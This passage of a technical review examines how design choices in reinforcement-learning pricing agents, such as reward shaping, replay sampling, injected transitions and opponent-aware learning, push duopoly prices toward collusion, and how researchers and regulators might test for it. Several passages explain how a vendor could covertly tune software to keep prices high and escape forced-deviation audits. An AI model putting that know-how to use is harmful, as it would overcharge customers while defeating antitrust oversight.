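for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the potential is 1 after a round in which both firms charged 1.925, and 0 otherwise. With $\delta=0.95$, the agent receives 0.95 on reaching that state and −0.05 for every further round there. The discounted total is zero. A weight on the rival's profit, by contrast, pays out again in every round of cooperation, and the agent never has to pay it back.

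*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that potential-based shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends this to several agents with different interests. Potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium and creates no new ones, while any other form of shaping changes the equilibria in some games. According to *MARS-RA* (2026), the guarantee also holds for potentials that change during training.

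But a repeated pricing game has many equilibria, some competitive and some collusive, and the guarantee doesn't determine which one the agents learn. Rearranging the Q-learning rule shows that a shaped learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose table starts $\Phi(s)$ higher in each state. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem on the route to Pavlov excludes tables with the same starting values in every state. If cooperation starts at 5 everywhere, a potential of 1 after mutual cooperation has the same effect as starting cooperation at 6 in that state, so that exclusion no longer applies. Shaping could therefore help steer two learners into collusion even though it changes no equilibrium.

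*SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping may improve or worsen performance with several agents, that it must use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm, and that deep Q-networks have no proven guarantee of optimality. Its experiments mostly did not meet the discount-factor requirement, apparently with little effect. *ARMS* (2026) reports that more exploration reduced premature convergence to poor behaviour. Preserving the equilibria does not prevent this problem.

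### Whose payoffs count

A prosocial weight that leads agents to keep the river clean in Clean Up will also lead sellers to keep prices high in the pricing game. Everyone who depends on the river is an agent in the game, so the reward counts their payoffs, but it doesn't count the customers' losses because the customers are not agents.

A designer could also add consumer surplus to the reward. If each firm's reward includes its rival's profit with a weight of 1 and consumer surplus with a weight of $v$, the markup condition becomes $p-c=(1-v)\,\mu/(1-2q)$. The price returns to the Nash level when $v$ is about 0.89, and a much smaller weight leaves the firms partly colluding. At $v=1$, the firms price at cost. Firms would have to estimate consumer surplus from demand, and they would be training their software to give up profit.

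The opposite mistake is easier to make. Many firms buy their pricing software, and Chica and colleagues point out that a vendor serving competing firms makes the design choices for all of them. A vendor that trained its product to maximise its clients' combined profit would be setting $w$ to 1, and each client might believe that the program maximised that client's own profit.

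## Choosing which past experience an agent learns from

A designer can also change which transitions an agent keeps in its replay buffer and how often it samples each one, without changing its reward. This can move prices substantially even when the buffer holds only rounds that were actually played, whereas CURB adds invented transitions.

### Old data about a rival that has changed

Uniform replay can mislead an agent whose rival has recently changed its policy.

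Suppose a rival has just learned to respond to a price cut by charging 1.473 for one round before returning to 1.925, which is enough to make cutting unprofitable. In the punishment round, the agent can earn at most 0.223, by charging 1.473 too. But suppose four fifths of the agent's stored transitions from the round after a cut come from a time when the rival ignored cuts and kept charging 1.925. In those transitions, charging 1.473 earned the agent 0.368. The average across the old and new transitions is 0.339, slightly more than the 0.337 from cooperation, so the agent keeps cutting even though the rival now punishes cuts.

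Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, proposed another reason why uniform sampling might lower prices. An ordinary Q-learner updates on each round as it happens, and a rival's policy barely changes over a short run of rounds. Learning from consecutive rounds may therefore help two agents settle on high prices together, but uniform sampling breaks up these runs by drawing rounds at random.

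Han's direct evidence for this is weak. It is a plot of the correlation between an agent's consecutive prices, calculated over the latest 128 pairs. The correlation drifts smoothly over time, whereas the same calculation on randomly drawn prices shows no pattern. But each window shares all but one of its pairs with the previous window, so the correlation would drift smoothly even if the agent priced at random. Changing the sampling rule and seeing what happens to prices is more informative.

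### Uniform, recent and rank-based sampling

Han did this with pairs of DQN agents in the standard duopoly. Each pair trained for a million rounds, with a buffer of 2,000 transitions and batches of 128. Three sampling rules gave these results:

| Sampling rule | What each agent learns from | Final prices |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random draws from the buffer | Mostly 1.47 and 1.51 |
| Recent | The latest 128 rounds | Slightly above 1.51 |
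| Rank | Random draws from rounds in which it earned no more than its rival | 1.79 |

The uniform agents' average price was about 1.50. If both firms charged that price, the collusion index would be about 0.10, compared with about 0.89 if both charged 1.79.

Favouring recent rounds therefore had only a small effect. If random sampling were the main obstacle to collusion, removing it should have brought prices much closer to the 1.78 common among Calvano and colleagues' tabular agents. Han suggests that favouring recent rounds restores only part of what a tabular learner experiences, because the network still ignores the order of rounds within a batch.

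Results for tabular agents were also mixed. When the agents updated on a random transition from a buffer of 2,250 instead of the latest one, both low prices and prices of 1.91 and above became more common across 500 runs. Many runs still ended well above the Nash price.

### Why forgetting successful price cuts raises prices

The rank rule had a much larger effect. The DQN agents reached 1.79 within about 375,000 rounds, and the two-price game shows how this can happen without any threat. An agent using the rank rule discards every round in which it charged 1.473 against a rival charging 1.925, because it earned more than the rival. That leaves these payoffs in its buffer:

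| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges 1.473 | 0.223 | Discarded |
| Agent charges 1.925 | 0.118 | 0.337 |

The low price now appears to earn 0.223 every time, so the high price appears better when the rival charges 1.925 in more than about 48% of rounds. In the real game the low price always earns more, but the agent has discarded the evidence of this.

With 15 prices, the same filter can hold both firms at a high price once they reach it, because an agent never learns from a successful price cut. If both charge 1.79 and one tries 1.75, its profit rises from 0.325 to 0.338, but it discards the round because it earned more than its rival. If it tries 1.83 instead, its profit falls to 0.310, and it keeps the round and learns not to raise its price.

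This argument also allows prices above the monopoly level. When Han gave tabular agents a wider range of prices and started their tables at zero, the rank rule led them to the highest available price, 2.19. At that price, each firm would earn about 0.288, less than the 0.337 it would earn at the monopoly price.

The forced-deviation test confirmed that punishment was not involved. After one DQN agent cut its price for one round, both agents charged the old price in the next round. Their policies gave the same price in every state, so CURB's penalty would not have affected them.

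### Relative experience replay

The 2025 revision of Han's paper replaces this all-or-nothing filter with an adjustable one, relative experience replay. Each stored transition has an underperformance count, which goes up when the agent earns less than a rival. If transition $k$ has count $u_k$, the agent draws it with probability

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{\eta u_k}}{\sum_l e^{\eta u_l}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole buffer. This is the softmax function. With a positive coefficient $\eta$, the agent replays its underperformance more often, and with a negative one it replays it less often. At zero it draws uniformly. For a buffer of three transitions, the probabilities would be:

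| Underperformance count | $\eta=0.02$ | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=-0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 37% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 67% | 33% | 30% |

The effect of a coefficient depends on how far apart the counts are. If the counts were 0, 500 and 1,000, a coefficient of −0.002 would be as selective as 0.02 is in the table, but in the opposite direction.

With two tabular agents, a coefficient of 0.02 produced a collusion index of 0.83. With a coefficient of −0.002, most runs fell below the Nash level. Below that level, customers do better than under ordinary competition, but each firm could earn more by raising its own price.

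The setting that produced collusion between two agents did not work for three:

| Number of agents | Coefficient | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.47 |

Three agents needed a coefficient five times as large as two agents did, and still colluded less. Because the coefficient's effect depends on how many firms compete, a vendor could not expect one positive setting to produce high prices in every market, and a regulator could not declare a particular coefficient safe.

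The baseline makes the size of the effect hard to judge. In the tabular experiments, the agents with a coefficient of zero had a buffer of one transition and a batch of one, so they were ordinary Q-learners. Moving from that baseline to a coefficient of 0.02 changes the buffer and the batch as well as the weighting. A proper control would draw uniformly from the same large buffer, because the 2021 experiment shows that this alone can change tabular agents' prices. Comparing a positive coefficient with a negative one is more informative, as long as the buffer and batch stay the same.

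The low prices are also harder to explain than the high ones. An agent that kept only the rounds where it earned at least as much as its rival would forget every time the rival had undercut it. Charging 1.925 would then appear to earn 0.337 every time, which ought to encourage high prices. A small negative coefficient weakens the memories of being undercut without deleting them, but the two-price game does not explain why that would push prices below the Nash level.

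### Unequal costs and mixed pairs

Replaying underperformance works differently when firms have different costs. Han lowered the second firm's unit cost from 1 to 0.5 in the 2021 experiments:

| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| Monopoly | 2.20 | 1.70 |
| DQN, uniform sampling | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| DQN, rank rule | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Tabular, rank rule | 1.55 | 1.60 |

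Uniform sampling again left prices close to the Nash equilibrium. Under the rank rule, the low-cost firm charged more than its high-cost rival, whereas it would charge less at both the Nash and the monopoly prices. Han explains that the rule draws the firms towards prices at which they earn similar profits.

This kind of collusion would reduce the low-cost firm's profit. At the prices the DQN agents reached, the firm would earn about 0.437 per round, compared with 0.454 at the competitive (Nash) prices. The high-cost firm's profit would rise from 0.122 to 0.339.

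A firm also gains little by adopting the rank rule alone. When a DQN agent using the rank rule competed with one using uniform sampling, the rank-rule agent mostly charged 1.55 and the uniform agent 1.51. At those prices, the rank-rule agent would earn 0.235 and the uniform agent 0.256. Two uniform agents charging 1.50 would earn 0.234 each, so nearly all the benefit of one firm's change goes to its rival.

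Pairing a uniform DQN agent with an ordinary tabular one gave less stable results, and some runs showed no sign of settling. In one run that did settle, the DQN agent charged 1.59 while the tabular agent cycled through 1.79, 1.63, 1.71 and 1.59. According to its table, the tabular agent would have cut its price if the DQN agent had done so. The DQN agent prices competitively against a copy of itself, but here it benefited from prices well above the Nash level. Han asks, without answering, whether the DQN agent's owner should share responsibility for those prices.

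When a tabular agent and a DQN agent both used the rank rule, they settled at 1.83, and the tabular agent no longer responded to cuts in this way. Han suggests that the tabular agent had learned to expect the DQN agent to return to its usual price.

### Conflicting results from deep Q-networks

Uniform replay is standard in DQN, so if it prevented collusion, DQN agents should price competitively in every market. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found close to competitive pricing in the standard duopoly. Over 20 runs, DQN pairs had an index of about 0.1, compared with about 0.6 for tabular pairs.

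Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to replay, which breaks up the correlations between rounds, but they did not train a DQN with any other sampling rule. The agents also differed in how they represented values and how long they trained, with 100,000 rounds for DQN and a million for tabular agents. The low index also depends on the market. Where the cheaper seller wins every customer, DQN pairs scored about 0.3 and tabular pairs about 0.5.

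In an experiment from the same paper, Deng and colleagues trained two tabular agents together, froze one, and let a new DQN agent learn against it. Because the frozen agent never changed, old data could not mislead the DQN agent. The frozen agent continued to charge about 1.80, and the DQN agent settled at about 1.60, almost exactly the best one-round reply. The DQN agent's index was mostly above 1, while the tabular agent's was close to 0. This matches the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which found that trained tabular agents leave profitable deviations open. The experiment also shows that a DQN can learn to exploit a high-priced rival when the rival stays the same.

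Other researchers found that DQN agents collude with each other. Hettich, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Tacit Collusion*, reports that they did so consistently and began raising prices after the equivalent of about a month, or roughly 22,000 rounds at the 30 price changes per hour that the thesis uses elsewhere to convert rounds into time. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew and when firms used different algorithms.

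Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, found collusion in a market modelled on airline tickets. Two sellers each have a fixed stock and 20 rounds to sell it before the market resets. Limited stock makes undercutting less useful because a seller can't serve all the customers it wins. This raises the Nash price to 1.693 but leaves the monopoly price at 1.925.

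Across 100 pairs, DQN agents averaged an index of 0.23 late in training. This isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because for the same average gain, the index is lower when firms gain unequally. Two firms with profit gains of 0.1 each score 0.1, while firms with gains of 0 and 0.2 score 0.05. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the stock limits, which brings the market closer to the standard duopoly, DQN agents colluded more strongly and were still becoming more collusive when training ended.

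The main differences between these experiments are:

| | Han | Deng and colleagues | Friedrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN result | Near Nash | Index about 0.1 | Index 0.23, own version |
| Training rounds | 1 million | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Buffer size | 2,000 | Not stated | 200,000 |
| Random pricing at the end | About 0.005% | Not stated | 1.5% |
| Agents observe | Last prices | Last prices | Last prices, stocks and time |
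| Horizon | Ongoing | Ongoing | 20-round episodes |

**Buffer size.** The buffers differ by a factor of 100, but in the opposite direction from what the argument about old data would predict. Friedrich and colleagues found that larger buffers increased collusion but made the two agents' prices converge less reliably. They suggest that an agent drawing from a large buffer is less likely to learn immediately from a rival's occasional price cut, and so less likely to react to it. Old data may thus keep an agent from learning that its rival punishes price cuts, or keep it from abandoning a high price after a single cut.

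Buffer size alone does not explain the disagreement. Han also tried a buffer of 200,000 and saw no significant difference. CURB's untreated DQN agents used a buffer of 10,000 and colluded.

Agents can differ in how often they reuse each transition. Han's agents updated every round with a batch of 128, so they drew each transition an average of 128 times before it left the buffer. The agents in the ticket market updated after every fourth episode, or every 80 rounds. If each update used a single batch of 64, they drew each transition less than once on average. Friedrich and colleagues found that updating less often increased collusion up to a point, so this difference could matter more than the size of the buffer.

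An agent needs some random exploratory prices in its data to learn how its rival responds to them. Halfway through Han's training, an agent's buffer would contain only about 13 of its own random prices, and by the end it would usually contain none. In the ticket market, the final buffer would contain about 4,700 such prices. But changing the initial exploration rate made little difference there, and neither study varied the final rate on its own.

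**State and horizon.** The extra information the agents observe explains little of their collusion. Hiding the time from the ticket sellers lowered the DQN index from 0.23 to 0.19, and hiding the rival's stock lowered it to 0.21. The short horizon should make collusion harder. No punishment can follow the last round, so rational sellers would compete in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The agents instead colluded for most of the episode and cut their prices only near the end. Longer episodes led to more collusion.

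**Average or discounted profit.** Hettich changed DQN's objective from discounted profit to average profit per round, because standard DQN suits tasks with a natural end. This might encourage collusion, because future punishment is no longer discounted. But Deng and colleagues' pseudocode for DQN also uses average profit, although their equations use a discount factor. If their program followed the pseudocode, using average profit was not enough to produce collusion.

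**Whether the network uses the rival's price.** Han's DQN agents always learned to charge one price whatever had happened in the previous round, so they could not punish. There is a simple reason for this in the 2021 baseline, which Han does not identify. The network calculates its values as

$$f(s)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1s+v_1)+v_2,$$

where $s$ contains the last prices and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Han starts $W_1$, $W_2$ and $v_1$ at zero so that the initial values match those of Calvano and colleagues. But the update to $W_2$ is proportional to the output of the hidden layer, which is zero, and the updates to $W_1$ and $v_1$ are proportional to $W_2$, which is also zero. None of them can ever change. The network can adjust only $v_2$, a list of 15 numbers that doesn't depend on the last prices.

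As described, the baseline agents have no memory. Calvano and colleagues' tabular agents without memory also ended up close to competitive prices, so random replay may have had little to do with Han's result. Han noticed that training changed only $v_2$, but interpreted this as the algorithm's own choice. The comparison of the three sampling rules is still fair for agents without memory, because all three were tested with the same network.

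This cannot be the whole explanation, because networks with random starting weights also priced near the Nash level, as did a network with ten hidden layers, and Han still found constant policies after removing $v_2$. The reason is unknown in those cases. By contrast, the DQN agents in the ticket market charged less after their rival had cut its price, and they reacted more strongly without stock limits. When an agent in that market was forced to cut its price, its total profit for the episode did not change, so the deterrent was weak but present.

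The effect of the learning rate also differed between markets. At Han's default of 0.01, uniform agents priced near the Nash level. At 0.00001 they ended around 1.61, and at 0.000001 they reached 1.67, although at that lowest rate their final prices depended heavily on where they had started. In the ticket market, lower learning rates led to more competition instead. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by running one program in one market, changing the buffer size, update frequency and starting weights separately, and applying the forced-deviation test each time.

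### An algorithm that discards old data

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) provides another test of the replay explanation. A PPO agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy several times on that batch, and then discards the batch, so it never learns from a rival's old behaviour. If old, randomly drawn data kept DQN agents competitive, PPO agents should collude more.

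In the ticket market, PPO's collusion index averaged 0.43 after only 20,000 rounds, nearly twice DQN's. In the standard duopoly, however, Deng and colleagues found that PPO scored close to 0, slightly below DQN. Their account of replay can't explain PPO's low score, since PPO doesn't use a replay buffer. They suggest instead that PPO's small, gradual updates stop it from settling on a high price. Yet Frick's PPO agents scored above 0.80 in the same kind of duopoly, charging high prices whatever their rival did.

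How PPO uses its fresh data appears to matter more than the data's freshness. Friedrich and colleagues found that more passes over each batch increased collusion, because the agent fitted its policy more closely to its current rival. They could also make PPO agents compete from start to finish by filling each batch with many episodes played in parallel. PPO picks its prices partly at random, so these episodes differ. The agent then has trouble inferring its rival's underlying policy and learns the competitive reply.

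Engineers often run episodes in parallel to speed up training, so a firm might make its software more competitive without intending to. But the method requires many copies of the market at once, which is easy in a simulator and much harder for a firm learning from live sales.

### Misuse, and what the agent must know

The coefficient can raise or lower prices depending on its sign, so whoever chooses it decides who benefits. A firm that wants high prices has a reason to make it positive, and a negative value can reduce the firm's profit. The firm could also defend a positive coefficient on ordinary business grounds. Han cites research finding that about 43% of firms in one database tie some pay to performance relative to competitors, and considers it more natural for a firm to replay its failures or recent experience than to replay experience at random.

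This would also be hard for an outsider to notice, because the agent's reward is still its own profit and engineers routinely replay some transitions more often than others. Han recommends that authorities test firms' algorithms directly, since a small change to the code can greatly alter prices. An auditor who ran only a forced-deviation test would find no punishment in the rank-rule agents and might wrongly clear them. The auditor would also need to check whether an agent takes an obvious opportunity to undercut.

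Like the rewards that count other agents' payoffs, the method requires information about what rivals earn. In the symmetric duopoly, an agent can identify the rounds in which it underperformed from public prices alone, because every price on the usual grid is above 1.25, and above that level the firm with the lower price always earns more. If costs differ, the firm with the lower price may not earn more, so the agent must estimate its rival's costs to know which rounds to replay.

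## Changing what an agent expects of its rivals

A Q-learner's table contains only estimates of discounted profit, so the agent holds no explicit belief about how a rival will respond to a price cut. But if price wars have followed its past cuts, the low values it has learned for the states after a cut deter it from cutting again, much as fear of retaliation would deter a human manager.

A designer can try to change what an agent expects of its rivals by adding invented experience or by having the agent calculate what other prices would have earned. Some pricing programs instead use an explicit model of demand or of the rival, and these models can raise prices whether or not they are accurate.

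### Injecting unpunished price cuts

Every 100 rounds, CURB's belief injection gives each agent five synthetic transitions in which the agent charges a low price while its rival keeps cooperating. The reward is the exact profit at those two prices, so the designer must know demand and costs. CURB's rule for labelling defections does not require this knowledge. A tabular agent immediately updates its table using each transition. A deep Q-network stores the transitions in its replay buffer, where they make up just under 5% of the contents, so an average batch of 32 includes one or two.

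Synthetic price cuts are a small share of training, but late in training they provide nearly all of an agent's experience of unusual prices. In the second half of a three-million-round run, a tabular agent chooses a price at random only about 620 times but receives 75,000 synthetic price cuts.

Sivachandran and Paleja reason that an agent cooperates because it expects to be punished for cutting its price, so experience of unpunished cuts should make cooperation look worse than cutting. But injection alone left prices near the baseline. The update rule may explain why, though the explanation below is original analysis, not a published result.

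Suppose two agents charge 1.925, with profits divided by the monopoly profit as in CURB. Continuing to cooperate is worth 1/0.05, or 20. An agent that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 1.22 immediately. If the rival's retaliation lowers the value of the next state to 19, the cut is worth 1.22 + 0.95 × 19, or 19.27. That is just under 4% less than cooperating, similar to the loss that Calvano and colleagues measured after forced cuts.

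With a learning rate of 0.15, one injected cut changes the table entry as follows:

$$Q\leftarrow 0.85\times 19.27+0.15\times\left[1.22+0.95\,V(s')\right].$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the state that follows the cut. Sivachandran and Paleja do not specify which state that is, and the result depends on it:

| State after the injected cut | Value of that state | Target | Entry after one update |
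|---|---|---|---|
| The prices just charged, 1.66 and 1.925 | 19 | 19.27 | 19.27 |
| Both prices at 1.925, as if nobody had cut | 20 | 20.22 | 19.41 |

The first row is the more natural reading, because the state in this game is the last pair of prices. But under that reading, the injected cut is identical to a real one. Firms set prices simultaneously, so a rival can't retaliate until the round after the cut, and the table's value of 19 already reflects that retaliation. The injected transition doesn't change this value, so the agent still expects to be punished.

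This reading would also explain why injection helped when combined with the penalty. Once the penalty stops rivals from retaliating, the state after a cut can recover its value of 20, and cutting becomes worth 20.22. An agent that has almost stopped exploring may never learn this. Injection supplies the missing trials, so it would add exploration rather than change what the agent expects of its rival.

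In the second row, the injected experience is false. After ten such updates, the entry passes 20 and the agent cuts its price in the market. Ten updates take two batches if every transition uses this price and this state. The rival retaliates, and one update from real experience lowers the entry from 20.03 to 19.92. The next batch raises it above 20 again. The agent would cut its price occasionally, with high prices in between, for as long as the rival kept retaliating.

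An injected transition could also begin in a state where the agent has already cut its price and the rival would normally be retaliating. If the rival charges 1.925 there too, the false profit raises the value of that state. If such transitions were repeated often enough and never corrected, they would raise that value to 1.22/0.05, or 24.4. Running the injection-only condition separately with each kind of transition would show which explanation is right.

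Real play corrects a false expectation of leniency much faster than a false expectation of retaliation. An agent that expects leniency will cut its price and see its rivals retaliate, while an agent that expects retaliation has no reason to cut, so it seldom discovers its mistake.

A software vendor could exploit this by injecting synthetic transitions in which a price war follows a price cut. An agent that explores in 0.25% of rounds tries any given price at random about once in 6,000 rounds. At CURB's rate of injection, it would receive 300 synthetic transitions over those 6,000 rounds. Two agents might then keep charging the monopoly price although neither had learned to retaliate. CURB's penalty would not detect this, because neither agent would be reacting to the other.

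### Calculating what other prices would have earned

Injection gives an agent the profits that a few untried prices would have earned, and synchronous updating does this for every price after every round. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) compared synchronous updating with ordinary Q-learning, which they call asynchronous because it updates only the estimated value of the price the agent charged.

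Their simplest agents have no memory and ignore future profits. After a round in which the rival charged $p_j$, a synchronous agent updates the value of every price $p$ by

$$Q(p)\leftarrow 0.9\,Q(p)+0.1\,\pi(p,p_j).$$

The sellers offer identical products at a unit cost of 2. The cheaper seller wins the whole market if its price is no higher than 10, so the monopoly price is 10. The Nash price is 2.03 or 2.13, slightly above cost because prices come from a grid of 100 values. Each agent initially assigns every price a value between 10 and 20, more than that price could ever earn, so it tries one price after another as the values fall, without ever experimenting at random.

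Asker and colleagues ran each condition 1,000 times:

| Firms | Median price, synchronous | Median price, ordinary | Ordinary runs ending above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 | 8.39 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.84 | 71.5% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 19.9% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.1% |

Synchronous pairs also learned much faster, settling in about 115 rounds instead of 4,550.

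In one ordinary pair, the two agents happened to charge the same prices several times and settled at 8.89 after 1,645 rounds. Each sold to half the market and earned 3.45. Either agent could have earned 6.79 by cutting its price to 8.79, but neither charged 8.79 again, so neither updated its value for that price. A synchronous agent would have calculated the 6.79 after every round and soon cut its price.

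Asker and colleagues prove that if synchronous agents ignore the future and their prices stop changing, those prices must form a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. This holds for a wide range of demand systems. Ordinary agents can stop at any price on the grid. The proof does not show that synchronous agents always settle, although they all did in the simulations.

Adding competitors is a less reliable remedy than it appears from the table. With six firms, 2.1% of ordinary runs ended above the Nash price when products were identical, but 60.6% did under logit demand.

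A firm can apply synchronous updating exactly only if it observes its rival's price and knows the demand formula. Asker and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent knows only its own costs and sales, and that demand falls as its price rises. If it sells nothing at a price of 5, it can infer that it would have sold nothing at any higher price, and it lowers the values it assigns to all those prices together. This version reduced prices far more than random experimentation did, and with less computation.

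The remedy is weaker when agents remember past prices and care about future profits, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Asker and colleagues found that synchronous learners then priced above the competitive level, though well below ordinary learners. The agent can calculate what a price cut would earn in the current round, but it must look up the value of the resulting state in its table. If agents never cut their prices, they never reach that state and never correct its value. The first reading of belief injection has the same problem.

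Some of the remaining markup works like a trigger strategy, because a low value after a price cut deters cutting. But Asker and colleagues also compared against models in which agents cannot respond to past prices, and so cannot punish cuts. They conclude that a significant part of the markup is unrelated to punishment.

### Models that leave out the rival

Most firms have to estimate demand. They commonly fit a demand curve to past prices and sales, charge the price that maximises profit on that curve, add the result to the data and repeat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that do this but leave their rivals' prices out of the estimate. These firms keep no record of who undercut whom and give no weight to future profit, so they cannot threaten each other.

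In the two-firm case, true demand is

$$q_i=a-b\,p_i+c\,p_j+\text{noise},$$

where $c$ measures how many customers a firm gains when its rival raises its price. Each firm instead fits a line that depends only on its own price. If the two prices have tended to rise together, the firm will have lost few customers whenever it raised its price, because its rival was raising its price too. The fitted line attributes this to loyal customers. Statisticians call the error omitted-variable bias, and here it changes the estimated slope from $-b$ to

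$$\hat\beta_i=-b+c\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}.$$

For two identical firms whose prices vary equally, the fraction is simply the correlation $\rho$ between their prices. Working through the pricing rule of Baek and colleagues, both firms stop adjusting when they charge

$$p=\frac{a}{2b-c(1+\rho)}.$$

With $a=b=1$ and $c=0.5$, the values in their main example, this gives:

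| Correlation between prices | Estimated slope | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.67 (Nash) |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.00 (monopoly) |

In this market, firms that deliberately put a weight of $\rho$ on each other's profit would charge the same prices as firms that make this statistical mistake. The mistake can therefore raise prices as much as a prosocial reward, even though each firm making it tries to maximise only its own profit.

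In earlier work, the correlation usually needed an outside cause, such as firms experimenting together. In Baek and colleagues' model, firms begin by varying their prices independently, and the correlation develops afterwards. Suppose both firms initially vary their prices around 0.5, below the Nash price. Each firm's first estimate is unbiased and leads it to raise its price to about 0.625. Because both prices rose together, each firm's next estimate understates how many customers it would lose by charging more. Both firms then raise their prices again, which strengthens the correlation.

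When two firms start well above the Nash price and cut their prices together, their prices become correlated, and the resulting bias makes them stop cutting before they reach the Nash price. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the Nash level whenever the firms' best replies to one another's starting prices would move all their prices in the same direction. With two firms, this condition holds for at least a quarter of the possible starting prices. For other starting prices, the theorem does not guarantee that prices end above the Nash level.

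When two or more identical firms start from the same average price, their long-run prices depend on whether that starting price is above or below the Nash price. As the initial variation becomes very small, firms that start between the Nash and monopoly prices end up where they began, while firms that start below the Nash price rise to the monopoly price unless a price cap stops them. Low introductory prices can therefore lead to higher final prices than starting slightly above the Nash price.

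Random demand makes the outcome less certain. In 2,500 simulated runs that started at a price of 0.66, just below the Nash price, about a quarter stayed near the Nash price and the rest ended close to the monopoly price. Each run had 100 rounds of initial variation and 9,900 rounds of estimated pricing, but high prices can emerge in fewer rounds.

Baek and colleagues simulated the Boston rental market with 801 representative rentals, each acting as a separate firm, and logit demand from earlier research on American housing. Rents rose above the competitive level within five pricing rounds, and most of the increase came within 50. Rents rose least when they started near the competitive level. Because the researchers set costs so that observed rents would be the Nash prices, the simulation shows what this software could do in such a market, but not whether Boston's actual rents are too high.

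Baek and colleagues go further than Wu and Zeevi, whose sellers also ignored rivals and could settle at almost any price, by identifying starting conditions that lead to higher prices. Both results suggest that including rivals' prices in the demand estimate would fix the problem. Having sellers keep varying their prices independently also helps, since it weakens the correlation between those prices. Baek and colleagues cite two recent papers in which firms that kept independently varying their prices converged to the Nash price.

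Prices that converge to the competitive level can still depart from it substantially along the way. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) compares several specifications of the firms' model and finds that all of them converge to the competitive outcome. But their price paths differ greatly because the specifications differ in their large deviations, which are rare but substantial departures from the expected path. An average over many runs can hide these departures, so a test of pricing software should examine how often prices leave the competitive level and how long they stay away, as well as where they end.

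### Anticipating how a rival will learn

Other methods give an agent a model of how its rival learns. The best-known early version is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes its policy to raise its own return while treating the other agent's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent also accounts for how its change will affect the other agent's next update.

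If each policy has a single parameter, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, the first agent follows the gradient

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_1}+\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2V_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}.$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the agents' expected returns, and $\eta$ is the size of the learning step the first agent expects the second to take. The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second term, the mixed derivative measures how the first agent's policy changes the direction in which the second agent learns, and $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$ measures whether that change benefits the first agent.

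In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents usually learned to cooperate and to answer defection with defection, as tit-for-tat does, while ordinary policy-gradient learners ended up defecting. Researchers treated this as progress because the cooperation harmed no third party.

The same term raises prices in a pricing game. As an illustration, take the linear market from Baek and colleagues' example, now with known demand, no costs and no memory, and let each policy be a single price. A firm benefits when its rival charges more, and the rival's best price rises with the firm's own, so both factors in the second term are positive. The firm therefore charges more than it would if it ignored the rival's learning. With $\eta=0.5$, the rival's expected step takes it exactly to its best reply, and the prices at which both gradients reach zero are:

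| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses LOLA | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Only firm 1 uses LOLA | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Both use LOLA | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.463 | 0.463 |

The increase is modest, about 18% of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price when both firms use LOLA. Here the extra term works only through the rival's response to a higher price. Agents that remember past prices could also learn to make high prices profitable for a rival and low prices costly, as they did with cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Such a punishment strategy could support much higher prices. Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators seek similar influence through an added reward.

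A firm that adopts LOLA alone gains less than its rival, because its higher price sends customers to the rival. Its gain also depends on guessing correctly how the rival learns. If the rival has stopped learning and always charges 0.667, the LOLA firm charges 0.711 to get the rival to raise its price, but the rival doesn't, and the LOLA firm loses about 0.4% of its profit.

The full method requires more information than competitors usually reveal. To calculate the extra term exactly, a firm must know its rival's policy parameters and payoff function. It can estimate the parameters from the rival's moves, but the payoffs also depend on the rival's costs. Firms could solve this problem by sharing their algorithms, but doing so might itself be evidence of an agreement.

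### Learning about one particular rival

An agent can also adapt to a rival by observing it, without making assumptions about how the rival learns. *Beyond Human Intervention* tests this with a deep Q-network that enters a market where a trained tabular agent, the incumbent, already sets prices. The paper calls this opponent modelling, although the newcomer does not forecast the incumbent's next price. Like other Q-learners, it estimates the value of each of its own prices, and those estimates implicitly reflect the incumbent's behaviour.

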